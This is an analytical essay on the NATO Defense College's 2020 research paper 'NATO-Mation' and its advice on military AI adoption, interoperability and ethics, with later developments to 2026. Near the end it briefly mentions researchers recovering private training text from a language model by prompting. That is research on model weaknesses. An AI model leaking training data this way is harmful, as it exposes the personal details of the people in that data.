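# "NATO-Mation": the NATO Defense College's 2020 paper on leading in the age of artificial intelligence

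## What the paper is and where it came from

*"NATO-Mation": Strategies for Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a research paper by Andrea Gilli, with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. It is about what NATO would have to do to make good use of artificial intelligence (AI). The NATO Defense College (NDC), which teaches senior officers and officials in Rome, announced the paper on 17 December 2020 as number 15 in its series of research papers. "NATO-mation" is Andrea Gilli's word for a process by which NATO would transform itself for the age of intelligent machines.

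NATO had no AI strategy when the paper came out. The allies adopted one ten months later, in October 2021. General André Lanata, a French air force officer, wrote the foreword and recommended the study as material for such a strategy. At the time, he led Allied Command Transformation (ACT), the NATO command responsible for developing future military capabilities. This account relies on Lanata's foreword, the College's announcement and catalogue, and separate works by Gilli and others, because the paper's full text, page count and chapter list were unavailable.

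### An alliance of thirty governments

NATO had thirty member states in 2020. Its main political body is the North Atlantic Council, which brings together representatives of every member country and oversees the alliance's political and military business (NATO Defense College, 2024). The Council decides by consensus rather than majority vote, so a single government can block, delay or weaken a proposal.

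Apart from a few jointly owned assets, the troops, ships and aircraft NATO would fight with also belong to its members' armed forces, as does most of the data their sensors collect. Advice to "NATO" is therefore advice to both its commands and its member governments. A NATO command can set up a software laboratory, as ACT had done by 2020, but thirty governments have to agree on common rules about who may see whose surveillance data and then apply them at home.

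This is why so much writing about NATO and technology comes back to interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces, equipment and data systems to work together. Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, extends the idea to law, pointing to NATO's tradition of "legal interoperability". In an operation, the alliance expects each member to act lawfully under whatever rules bind that country, rather than holding them all to a single body of law. Steven Hill, who was legal adviser to NATO's International Staff until February 2020, doubted that this would be easy with AI. France and the United States had each adopted principles for military AI by then, with some wording in common, but Hill thought it unclear whether the governments would agree on what those words required in a particular military use.

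Hill also saw a tension between the speed of AI and the slower pace of political decisions. If software shortens the time between a warning and a response, some allies may feel that it is taking the decision away from the Council or overriding consensus, and they may fear that a quick reaction will escalate a crisis. Hill worried about a backlash against military AI just when NATO needed an edge in it, and he suspected that the underlying problem would be trust. His argument is a forecast by someone who knew the institution well, and he gives no example of such a backlash.

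### The College, the Command and the status of a research paper

General Dwight Eisenhower called for the creation of the NATO Defense College in 1951. It opened in Paris and moved to Rome in 1966. Teaching is still its main work. By the College's own count, nearly 9,000 people from more than 60 countries have taken its 22-week Senior Course or a 10-week course for NATO members and partners. Under its *Mission*, a statement that follows guidance from the Council and NATO's Military Committee, the College serves the alliance "primarily through senior-level education", with research supporting the teaching.

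The College's Research Division does that research. Gaub (2024), its director, describes its work as strategic, looking two to five years ahead and helping decision-makers by "expanding policy options, raising awareness, and testing new ideas". She was writing four years after *NATO-Mation* appeared, but the description fits the paper well. The division presents ideas to people who can act on them but has no power to adopt them itself.

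ACT is much closer to the decisions. It is one of NATO's two strategic commands and is based in Norfolk, Virginia. As Hill recounts, ACT had taken a leading part in NATO's work on new technologies. It held an informal workshop on disruptive technologies for ambassadors and military representatives in March 2018, and a second in October 2019 on how data science and machine learning could improve the alliance's decision-making. ACT was also behind a roadmap for emerging technologies that relied on quick demonstrations in realistic conditions, so that NATO could learn early what a tool was good for and what threat it might pose if others used it.

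ACT was preparing its own contribution to a NATO AI strategy, and Lanata writes in his foreword that many of Gilli and colleagues' proposals "closely match" his command's efforts. He ends by saying that the study "comes in handy to make our case". This is a strong endorsement from a senior commander, but Lanata wanted money and political backing for innovation, so he had every reason to dwell on the proposals that suited ACT.

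None of this makes the paper NATO policy. A policy on AI would have needed the consent of all thirty allies, and College research papers don't go through that procedure. Becker, Reisinger and colleagues (2015) state in an earlier College conference report that the views in it are their own responsibility and "do not necessarily reflect the opinions" of the College or of NATO. The NATO Defense College's *Disclaimer*, a page on its website, covers how outsiders may reuse NATO's texts and pictures, so it does not settle the paper's status. The College says its research papers should be "analytical in nature" and relevant to NATO's challenges and policy-making, which fits advice better than policy.

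### The authors

Andrea Gilli had been a senior researcher at the College since October 2018 and ran its programme on the future of warfare. He wrote his doctorate, at the European University Institute near Florence, on why European countries cooperate in making arms, and then held research posts at Stanford and Harvard. During 2020 he also advised NATO 2030, the Secretary General's review of the alliance's future. Mauro Gilli was a senior researcher at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zürich, the Swiss technical university, in 2019, when he and Andrea Gilli wrote a policy brief for the College. The two had recently published an article in the journal *International Security* on why China had not caught up with American military technology. The College's announcement names Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman but gives no post or institution for either.

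It is unclear how the four divided the writing. The College's announcement credits the paper to Andrea Gilli "with" the other three, which suggests one lead author and three contributors. The NATO Defense College's *NDC Research Paper* catalogue lists only Gilli, but this is weak evidence because it also lists only him for an earlier volume that he edited and others contributed chapters to. The College used the words "edited by" when it announced that volume, but not when it announced *NATO-Mation*. On this evidence, *NATO-Mation* is a work by Gilli and three co-authors, and there is no good reason to call it an edited collection.

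### From a coined word to a set of proposals

Gilli was interested in a NATO strategy for AI before the term "NATO-Mation" existed. In 2018, the year he joined the College, he worked on a workshop about AI and the future of warfare that brought together roboticists, economists, historians and international lawyers to produce ideas for a possible NATO strategy.

The word "NATO-mation" comes from Gilli (2019), *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, a short College policy brief dated February 2019, which the College announced on 7 March. Gilli spends most of the brief trying to reassure readers that AI would probably not upset the world's economic and military balance as fast as many analysts feared. He gives his advice to NATO in the introduction and returns to it in the closing paragraphs. He writes that the alliance should begin a new transformation "directed toward the age of intelligent machines",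 which he calls NATO-mation. The name is plainly a play on "automation", though he does not explain it.

Gilli gave the process two purposes: to maintain and improve NATO's military superiority, and to ensure that its values and ethical commitments would still matter in a world with more intelligent machines. The 2019 brief explains why he wanted NATO-mation but gives very little practical guidance on how to carry it out. He mentions that infrastructure might be too small and skilled people might be hard to find, and says that NATO should start thinking about both problems.

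The College's next work, *The Brain and the Processor*, was longer and had a narrower subject, the difficulties of getting people and computer systems to work together. Gilli edited it, and the College announced it on 10 December 2019 as its Research Paper 6. One chapter, by Nadia Marsan and Steven Hill of NATO's legal office, is about international law and the military uses of AI. In the foreword, Antonio Missiroli, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, observed that most of the new technologies came from commercial companies rather than the usual defence suppliers, and reached the market very quickly. He wrote that data analytics, AI and autonomy would change how NATO and its possible adversaries operated, but that it was "still unclear exactly when and how". He cited the futurist Roy Amara's rule of thumb that people overestimate a new technology's effects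 in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

*NATO-Mation* followed a year later, while NATO's policy on AI was still unsettled. In April 2020, between the two publications, Hill reported that NATO's discussions of AI were at an early stage and that there was "no agreed NATO policy in this area". The paper's subtitle says it offers strategies, which the 2019 brief had lacked, and the foreword gives some evidence that it does. In it, Lanata refers to the study's "proposals" and names one, a "3S" approach to adopting AI, which he compares with ACT's motto about starting small, thinking big and scaling up.

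The forewords also differed in tone. In 2019, Missiroli had stressed how much nobody knew. In 2020, Lanata opened by saying there was "no question" that AI was a game changer for military affairs. The two men held different jobs and neither was writing for Gilli, so the contrast does not mean that the College had changed its mind. But the idea of NATO-mation, which began in a brief full of scepticism about the speed of change, reached its readers in 2020 with an urgent foreword.

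### What "AI" meant in 2020

In the 2019 brief, Gilli explains AI through machine learning and big data. Machine learning is the use of algorithms that improve with experience, and big data is the growing mass of digital material that supplies the experience. Together they let a machine carry out some activities that used to need a person, which he calls artificial intelligence. He attributes the progress to faster processors, advances in deep neural networks (programs made of many layers of simple calculations) and the growth of data. By his figures, the amount of electronic content had been doubling every 24 months, and 90 percent of all digital data was less than two years old.

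Suppose, for example, that an air force wants software to find vehicles in aerial photographs. People mark the vehicles in a large number of photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the marks, so nobody has to write rules for what a vehicle looks like from above. The finished program can search new photographs, often faster than an analyst could. It can't plan a supply convoy, which would require training a different program on different data.

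People at NATO mostly had limited uses of this kind in mind. In the foreword to the paper by Gilli and colleagues, Lanata lists recognising and predicting data, flagging abnormal behaviour, working out the best flight paths or flows of supplies, diagnosing problems, and steering swarms of vehicles. Hill picks out intelligence and surveillance, where software can search more material than human analysts could read, and cyber defence, where it can spot recurring patterns of attack and help to patch weak points before anyone exploits them. He also describes a disaster exercise in Serbia in October 2018, in which participants used AI to process aerial images of the simulated disaster site and so find victims sooner. Autonomous weapons dominated public debate but were not at the top of NATO's agenda. Hill says this was partly because governments were already discussing them at the United Nations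 in Geneva, but mainly because the technology of the day, and of the foreseeable future, was suited to more mundane uses.

A year after the paper, the definition of AI had hardly changed. Berger (2021), in *The Alliance in the loop*, a study for the NATO Defense College Foundation, still tied AI to "specific tasks" and large volumes of data. General-purpose language models, which can summarise a report, translate it and write computer code without separate training for each job, came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither Gilli's brief nor Lanata's foreword mentions anything like them.

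If every task needs its own data, whoever holds the data decides which tools can be built, and in NATO that is mostly the member states. Hill, who compares data to fuel, found no agreed transatlantic approach, in law or in policy, to the many legal questions it raises, including who owns it and on what terms others may use it. NATO did have some experience to build on, since the allies had worked out a way to share battlefield evidence so that courts could try foreign terrorist fighters. That was a much smaller task than pooling data for AI, and it still took long discussions among lawyers to reach consensus.

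## Why the authors thought NATO could keep its military lead

Andrea Gilli made the case in two College briefs in 2019, one he wrote alone in February and one he wrote with Mauro Gilli in December. In the February brief, Andrea Gilli answers three fears about AI: that it will suddenly shift wealth and power between countries, that it will help rivals catch up with or overtake NATO's armed forces, and that algorithms will turn diplomatic crises into wars. He accepts that new technology has sometimes had such effects, but he thinks they usually come slowly enough for NATO to prepare.

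### Steam engines, computers and sudden wealth

Gilli argues that a new technology can shift economic power quickly between countries only if it changes the sources of wealth fast and some countries can keep up while others can't. He thinks such fast change is rare. By his account, the steam engine took about a century to have its full effect, and computers, which appeared in the early 1950s, made no significant difference to productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. In the meantime, people had to improve other technologies, build infrastructure and change how they worked.

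Gilli admits that electricity and the fuel engine had "much more immediate consequences". But at a conference in December 2020, he made nearly the opposite point about electricity, that companies had to reorganise before they could use it well in production (proceedings in the NATO Defense College Foundation's *Game Changers 2020*, 2021). A technology can arrive quickly and still take a long time to be used well, so history supports a fairly wide range of forecasts for AI.

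American productivity figures so far look more like those that followed the computer than those that followed the fuel engine. In November 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This fits Gilli's expectation only loosely, because a national average mixes AI with everything else that affects output, and someone who expects a sudden jump later would predict the same slow start.

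### Could a rival use AI to overtake NATO?

Gilli argues that AI won't give a rival a military lead over NATO that is both quick and lasting. If AI is easy to get and easy to use in battle, a rival that gains an edge with it will soon lose that edge, because others will copy the tool or find a counter to it. If AI is hard to use in battle, nobody can overtake NATO with it quickly, and the alliance has time to adapt. He also warns that if a technology spreads fast, a country that spends heavily to develop it may end up subsidising its competitors.

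Gilli expected AI to be hard to use, and he cited the French navy as a precedent. In the mid-19th century, France tried to offset British superiority at sea with steam engines, iron hulls and explosive shells. Steam freed ships from the wind but limited their endurance. Iron hulls could not stay afloat when hit, and shells did not fly as far as solid shot. All three eventually transformed naval warfare, but Gilli wrote that this took almost a century. He thought software would have similar problems. A small error in automatic path control can take a vessel below its maximum depth or an aircraft above its ceiling, and an enemy can deliberately feed corrupted data into a system. He therefore expected competent armed forces to adopt intelligent machines only as fast as they solved such problems.

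The dilemma assumes that a technology which takes effect fast will also spread widely, but some don't. Nuclear weapons changed strategy within a few years, yet only nine countries have them. Slow technologies are also a problem for Gilli's argument. Sweijs and Osinga (2019), in *Maintaining NATO's Technological Edge*, point out that Western powers gained a decisive military lead from gunpowder and then from the Industrial Revolution, and kept it for several centuries. Steam may have needed a hundred years to mature, but much of the world still failed to catch up in that time. Sweijs and Osinga feared that AI might reward early adopters in the same way, and that NATO would lose its edge unless it invested more.

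Gilli nearly concedes the point when he notes that some countries may resist a technology for cultural reasons and that some armed forces may not grasp what it means for strategy, but he attributes this to the adopters rather than the technology. That explanation is fair, but it doesn't help a country that falls behind, and the main uncertainty in an alliance that now has 32 member governments is whether they will adopt the technology well. The dilemma works best for well-matched rivals. Missiroli (2021), in *High Tech, Low Take*, observes that comparable adversaries have often matched each other's technological advantages, even within the same war.

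In 2026 AI is both concentrated and spreading fast. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose tasks people can solve, the leading models scored under 1 percent in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. The strongest public models all come from American companies, but the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and only months behind. A lead that short does little for an army that takes years to buy and install software, but much more for one that can put a new model to use in weeks.

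### Torpedoes, algorithms and crises

Some people worry about escalation because they think algorithms, which lack human judgement and experience, will misread an enemy's actions. Gilli replies that weapons have long been automated. Torpedoes of the late 19th century automatically held their depth and corrected their course. Naval guns of the early 20th century relied on mechanical fire control to hit distant targets, and aircraft later carried electronics that did more calculations, and did them faster, than a pilot could.

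These examples show that armed forces have long trusted machines with calculation. They have little bearing on escalation, because a person decided whether the ship was hostile before launching the torpedo, and the machinery only controlled its depth.

Gilli's better reply is that the danger depends on countries having autonomous systems that work in battle, withstand most countermeasures and have everything they need to run. He thought very few countries would manage this. But a government in a hurry may field a system that isn't ready, and software that only advises commanders can also do harm. Roberto Manca of the Italian air force staff, who took part in the same debate as Gilli in December 2020, made this case in the NATO Defense College Foundation volume. He said AI is bad at understanding context, so using it to support decisions could make leaders more likely to misinterpret an opponent's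 signals and could speed up escalation. He also thought a state might take destabilising steps because it wrongly believed that a rival's AI could stop it from retaliating.

### Why cheap drones need analysts

The most useful idea in the February brief is about complements, the things a new technology needs to be useful, such as data, bandwidth, skilled people and suitable organisation. When a technology gets cheaper, people use more of it and need more of its complements. Drones, for example, made live video from far away much easier to obtain, but that video requires bandwidth to carry it and analysts to watch it. Gilli argues that shortages of both hold back operations however cheap the drones are.

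An air force that keeps ten drones in the air around the clock, with one analyst per drone in each of three shifts, needs 30 analysts. If it buys ten more drones, it needs 60. If it can find only 40, nobody will be watching the footage from about seven of its twenty drones at any given time. More drones won't help until it trains more people. Bandwidth can run short just as easily. According to Gilli (2025), in a set of lecture slides called *Future Warfare*, a single Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, used five times as much satellite communications in Iraq in 2003 as the 1991 Gulf War did.

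Gilli expected AI to create shortages of its own. In his December 2020 talk, he said that very few companies could make advanced chips, top software engineers were scarce, and people had to clean the data before a machine could learn from it. He thought AI would also be hard to exploit without 5G networks, which were expensive and slow to build. Commanders used to relying on experience would have to learn to think in probabilities. No military service is built around algorithms the way an air force is built around aircraft, so none had a strong interest of its own in promoting the technology.

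AI can watch the video itself, which is an obvious objection to the complements argument. Manca told the same audience that armed forces had too few analysts to make sense of all their data, and he saw this as a reason to want AI. Software that sorts images eases that shortage, but people then have to check the software. In a March 2026 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dominika Kunertova identifies the human as the most vulnerable part of military AI. People fall for phishing, have cognitive biases, and risk losing skills as they delegate more tasks to machines. The argument therefore still holds, although the scarce complement may no longer be the one Gilli chose.

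The need for complements slows everyone down, however, so they protect NATO's lead only if NATO has more of them than its rivals. Gilli was confident about Russia, which he thought lacked the technological base to compete in AI. He suggested that Vladimir Putin might have described AI as a key to controlling the world in order to cause panic in NATO. If Russia really wanted to move money from nuclear weapons and submarines into AI, he wrote, NATO should probably encourage it. His argument about China was longer.

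### Why stolen plans are not enough

In the December brief, *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that the complexity of modern technology has made it harder to copy advanced weapons, invent better ones, or undermine them with cheap new tools. They think this is especially true of ships and aircraft that must operate against a capable enemy. They advise NATO to target its investments more closely, use its members' industrial specialisms, and experiment early with new technologies.

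*NATO-Mation* takes its argument about copying from a 2019 journal article by Gilli and Gilli, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Scholars of international relations often assume that rising states have what the article calls an "advantage of backwardness", because they can borrow research that others have paid for. Imperial Germany did build a rival to the *Dreadnought*, Britain's big-gun battleship, but the Gillis argue that this kind of borrowing no longer saves time or money. They point to China's difficulty in matching American fighter jets.

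Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Military Technology*, report that the software of an American fighter grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. They cite a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines for the US aerospace industry in 2000, and at that rate the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects. The fix for one defect may be incompatible with the fix for another. In hardware, a couple of screws out of line with the airframe can make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar. Engineers solve such problems by long trial and error, and they never write down some of what they learn, so a spy who steals the drawings doesn't get that knowledge.

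The Soviet Union obtained designs for Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and built an aircraft that looked like it but was deficient in many respects. By some accounts, China stole about 50 terabytes of data on American stealth aircraft. Its J-20 fighter still had features that made it easier for radar to detect, and its Chinese-made engines were unreliable and underpowered. The Gillis add in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

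Some of their best examples, though, come from NATO members. A group of European allies took two decades to field a system similar to Aegis, the US Navy's anti-missile defence. Spain had almost finished developing a submarine when its engineers found it would not be able to resurface. If close allies with access to each other's industries have this much trouble, the argument explains an American lead better than a NATO one.

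It also applies better to aircraft than to algorithms. Anyone can perfectly copy a downloadable AI model, but not a jet engine. The Gillis can partly answer this by pointing to Aegis. More than 75 percent of its components are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, yet in 2019 it still had no equal. The hard part was making thousands of components work together. AI built into a complicated weapon may be just as hard to reproduce, even when the model itself is free.

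Other analysts were less confident about China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union had never done. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece from 2025, goes further and says that China has caught up with the West or even passed it. It opens with a Pakistani officer's boast about "kills" and an American defence secretary's warning about hypersonic missiles, which are weak evidence for so large a claim. But the Gillis' verdict on the J-20 is now seven years old and doesn't show what China can build today. They had also accepted that a determined country could succeed through a long and very expensive effort, so Chinese success would not refute their argument, though it would reduce the lead they were counting on.

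### Drones and algorithms in Ukraine

In February 2019 Gilli called the new technologies "so far unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective". Five years later NITECH, a NATO technology magazine, reported that AI and autonomous systems "already play a decisive role on the battlefield", citing Ukraine. A NATO magazine has reason to promote innovation, but Gilli's own 2025 slides list ubiquitous drones and precision based on algorithms among the features of the war. The technologies have come into military use much faster than his comparison with the French navy suggested.

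His point about fast-spreading technology has held up better. In 2019, Sweijs and Osinga counted more than 100 states with military drones, along with armed groups such as Islamic State and Hizbullah. In Ukraine, both armies fly many drones and each keeps finding ways to jam or shoot down the other's, so an advantage seldom lasts long.

NATO's commands now use AI for both office work and operations. Allied Command Transformation expects AI FELIX, a tool that classifies and labels documents, to support more than 20,000 users. Amanda Gustave, chief data officer at NATO's military headquarters in Europe, also leads its task force on the Maven Smart System, which brings battlefield data together for commanders (Gustave 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*).

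### Gilli's caution and Lanata's urgency

In his foreword to the paper by Gilli and colleagues, General Lanata calls AI a game changer and predicts that it will bring "radical improvements to all military functions". He also mentions the American defence scholar Frank Hoffman's view that AI may even alter the nature of war. Although they worried about NATO's lead, Sweijs and Osinga thought such a change was still a long way off. Gilli's 2025 slides, made after three years of fighting in Ukraine, include the line "War is not changing".

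Lanata and Gilli are closer on what stands in the way. Lanata wrote that the technology is less of an issue than the organisational and cultural effort needed to benefit from it, which is very close to Gilli's point about complements. Gilli thought the slow work of building complements was a reason not to panic, but Lanata thought it was a reason to hurry, because commercial technology could be obsolete before the usual procurement system had bought it. He wanted NATO to reorganise "with a prime focus on speed". The progress of AI models in 2026 favours Lanata on this point, because if the tools change every few months, an alliance that waits for them to mature will never adopt them.

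*NATO-Mation* probably kept most of the 2019 position. At the conference of 10–11 December 2020, a week before the College announced the paper, Gilli still offered "a more reassuring view" and emphasized chips, clean data, networks and people. But he was speaking only for himself, and his talk doesn't show whether his three co-authors had moved the text closer to Lanata's urgency.

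## What NATO was advised to do about adoption, interoperability and ethics

In his foreword, General Lanata credits Gilli and colleagues with a "3S" strategy for adopting AI and with the idea that an organisation's innovators should be "protected and nurtured". The other advice in the foreword is his own and is much more detailed.

### Starting small

Lanata never says what the three S's stand for. He calls ACT's motto about starting small, thinking big and scaling up "a concrete way to phrase" the strategy, so the two are close in meaning, but the S's may not stand for words in the motto.

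A command that follows the motto picks a modest problem, builds a tool for it quickly and extends the tool only if people find it useful. Little is lost if the trial fails, and if it succeeds the command has a working example to show doubtful officials. Thinking big matters even during the trial, because a tool that works with one office's files and network may be useless everywhere else.

Innovators need protection because the rest of a military organisation is busy with more urgent work. *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, 2021) contains the papers of an online conference that ACT and two Italian institutions held in November 2020. In one of them, Andrea Gilli reports on a working group in which a participant contrasted "doers", who run today's operations, with "developers", who prepare for future ones. NATO's doers are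 in Allied Command Operations and its developers are in ACT, and Gilli reports that the doers get more political attention.

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) had set up an Innovation Branch to shelter its developers, but a sheltered team may produce good software that nobody else can install. Edward Hunter Christie, who worked at NATO, wrote in the same volume that staff at ACT's Innovation Hub and the NATO Communications and Information Agency already built software in fast cycles, but that such methods were "unfamiliar or unknown" in many other parts of NATO.

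Gilli's working group also discussed a "recent report" from the College, which he does not name. Among other things, the report suggested that NATO could establish an "AI champion" to help allies understand and adopt AI. The champion would begin with small projects to check that a solution worked, then help with training. The report may be *NATO-Mation*, but the conference took place a month before the College announced that paper. The similar advice is weak evidence, because starting small is a common recommendation.

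### Lanata's programme

Lanata wanted NATO to begin with commercial applications that already worked, so that it could show results early and build support. He then wanted it to influence where investors put their money and how companies developed technology that only armed forces need. Companies can already sell NATO a translation tool, but they probably can't sell it a finished tool for spotting camouflaged air defences, because few commercial customers want one and governments hold most of the relevant images.

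Christie also wanted NATO to adopt DevSecOps, a way of building software in which development, security and operation go together in short cycles. It replaces the traditional "waterfall" model, in which an armed force writes down its requirements and the supplier finishes each step before starting the next. That model suits a warship, which has to meet a stable specification for decades. Under an "agile" model, developers start from a general description of the problem, give users an unfinished version and revise it repeatedly in response to their complaints. DevSecOps adds security work to every cycle instead of leaving it to a final inspection. AI makes this harder because the training data need the same continual care as the code.

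Agile development conflicts with the way defence ministries approve products, because officials want to know what a product will do before they sign off on it, and an agile product keeps changing. Outside developers also need security clearances and easy access to the users, the buildings and the data. In the summer of 2020, Lanata's command, ACT, agreed to work with the communications agency on spreading DevSecOps through NATO.

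Lanata asked NATO to apply its standard checklist for a new capability, which covers doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and interoperability. For a tool that searches drone video, NATO would have to decide which product to buy, when an analyst may rely on it, who corrects its mistakes, and where it runs. Gilli had worried about these complements to the technology in 2019.

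Lanata emphasised people in particular and said NATO needed a foundation of technology and talent, which he called an "Infostructure". Christie pointed out that an organisation adopting AI must first hire more staff, although people associate AI with job losses. He wanted defence organisations to recruit many technical experts, retrain some of their analysts, lawyers and logistics managers, and teach senior leaders what AI would mean for their decisions. Slow hiring and rigid pay rules made it harder to recruit the experts.

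Lanata also asked for more money. Trials are cheap. Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds promising inventions, gave £36.8 million to 226 proposals in 2018–19, by Christie's figures, or about £163,000 each. That pays for a prototype but won't keep a tool secure and up to date for thousands of users in 32 countries.

### AI FELIX and its successors

AI FELIX, ACT's document-labelling tool, is a good example of starting small because its task is narrow and a person can check the result by reading the document. Gilli's working group would have called it "enterprise AI", meaning software for personnel, finance and other routine work in a controlled setting, where failures are easier to predict and do less damage. "Operational AI", such as software that detects targets, has to work in much more varied conditions, and its failures matter more.

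Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is already working on more ambitious office tools. AI CLAIRE searches documents by what the user means rather than by matching words. AIDA is a chatbot that ACT hopes will also draft documents and query data. Eventually, each staff officer could have a team of AI agents to do research, prepare briefings and coordinate comments from colleagues.

Scaling up can therefore mean giving more people the same modest tool, as when AI FELIX spreads, or giving AI a job with higher stakes, such as having a team of agents write a general's briefing. The agents' mistakes are also harder to see, because the reader may never open the documents they left out. Good results with labels are little evidence that the agents will be reliable.

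ACT's early work with AI also went beyond office tasks. In 2020 its laboratory was exploring in a small trial whether AI could search public data to help intelligence staff assess the risks in a target area before and during missions.

### When suppliers and governments disagree

Lanata's programme depends on companies. He wrote that the commercial sector would continue to make AI available and that the question was whether armed forces were agile enough to take advantage of it. But *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) found that young engineers in places like Silicon Valley were usually not excited by military work. It also noted that in October 2022 a group of robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to weaponise their products. The pledge led NATO officials to think about how to improve the alliance's reputation with private companies.

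Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions from the company. Anthropic was willing to supply the government but insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons operations. President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March 2026.

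The courts disagreed. In San Francisco, a judge largely sided with Anthropic on free-speech grounds, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A federal appeals court sided with the government, at first only provisionally, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reported in April. On 25 September the court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, HSF Kramer wrote in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

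Lanata was right that companies would lead the technology's development, but he treated access to it mainly as a matter of speed. The Pentagon had very close ties to its supplier and still lost access, at least partly by its own choice, because the two could not agree on terms. NATO would find such terms harder to negotiate, since some of its members might welcome limits that others reject. If, as the appeals court reasoned, a supplier's influence over its model is a risk to the Pentagon, it is at least as great a risk to a European defence ministry, which has less power over an American company.

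NATO could reduce the danger by building tools that work with models from several suppliers. It could also run downloadable models on its own computers, where no company can withdraw them, although the best downloadable models are Chinese. Both options take more engineering than buying a finished product, which weakens the argument that mature commercial applications are a quick way to start.

### Two models and one commander

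Lanata says little about interoperability in the foreword. He mentions ACT's technical meetings, which deal with such problems "upstream", before countries finish building their systems, and its games, in which allies explore what a new technology might do. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, examined how AI could both hinder and improve cooperation between allies.

Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine responsible for NATO's intelligence policy, described one obstacle at a conference in May 2026. He asked his audience to imagine two countries' AI models, trained on different pictures, sending contradictory reports to one headquarters. "Which one does the commander use?" he asked, according to Autonomy Global's *NATO's GEOINT Imperative*.

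The models can give different answers even when they detect the same features in the same photograph. Suppose the photograph shows a vehicle with a long canopy, which appears on 80 percent of missile launchers and 20 percent of ordinary trucks. Ally A trained its model on pictures of a military base, where 50 of every 100 vehicles were launchers. Of those 100 vehicles, 40 launchers and 10 trucks had the canopy, so the model gives an 80 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Ally B trained its model on pictures of ordinary roads, where only 10 of every 100 vehicles were launchers. Of those, 8 launchers and 18 trucks had the canopy, so its model gives a 31 percent chance.

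Neither model has malfunctioned. A's figure suits a base and B's suits a road, so the commander could choose sensibly between them by knowing where the photograph was taken and what each ally had used for training. Averaging the two would give a figure that suits neither place. Lynch therefore wanted the allies to agree on how to train and document models, how to mark AI output, and how much confidence a report needs before anyone acts on it.

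He was confident that NATO could do this kind of work. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes him on the alliance's decades of common standards for air defence and data formats. But a standard data format only lets computers open each other's files, and doesn't help an officer decide whether to believe what is in them. The allies also have simpler problems to solve first. According to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), Lynch said they still shared commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, and needed to do the "unglamorous work" of making new rules on contracts, secrecy and release.

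Pooling the training pictures would remove some of the contradictions, but national laws make that difficult. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover defence, but Christie noted that some allies had extended parts of it to their armed forces. He suggested that allies could exchange trained models instead of data. One country would train a model on its own pictures and pass it to a second, which would train it further. He thought nobody could work out what was in the second country's pictures by comparing the model before and after that training, which was too optimistic. In December 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training text, some with personal details, by prompting a language model. A model that recognises vehicles would not leak secrets in the same way, but an intelligence service would want proof that its secrets were safe before handing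 one over.

Legal differences can stop allies from acting together even when their computer systems are compatible. Hill observed that most allies accepted that existing international law applied to military AI, so the difficulty lay in applying it. France's principles called for sufficient human control over AI, while the American principles required it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. If software marked forty vehicles as possible targets, for example, French officers might conclude that sufficient control means examining every picture, while American officers might think it enough to check a sample and keep the power to shut the system down. The French could then open the American list but not act on it.

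Hill wanted the allies to clear up such doubts but understood why governments hesitated. A firm position might hold back innovation or put a country that obeyed the rules at a disadvantage against one that didn't.

### Ethics and speed

Lanata wanted soldiers to have "informed trust" in machines and warned against "blind faith". An analyst with informed trust would know how often and under what conditions a tool is wrong, and would have the time and evidence to check it. Such trust is harder to maintain under DevSecOps, because what the analyst learned about one version may not be true of the next.

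Lanata also wanted decision procedures that gave people a role suited to each kind of decision, in line with the allies' laws and ethical principles. Under such procedures, software might reroute a supply truck by itself but only advise on an air strike. Lanata does not say which decisions software should be allowed to make alone. Christie expected people to stay in charge mainly because machines could not cope alone with everything that happens in combat, so commanders would not trust them with certain tasks. That was a fair judgement in 2020, but it gets weaker as the machines improve. If commanders come to trust them, only law and ethics will keep a person involved in the decision, and the allies will need to have agreed on what these require.

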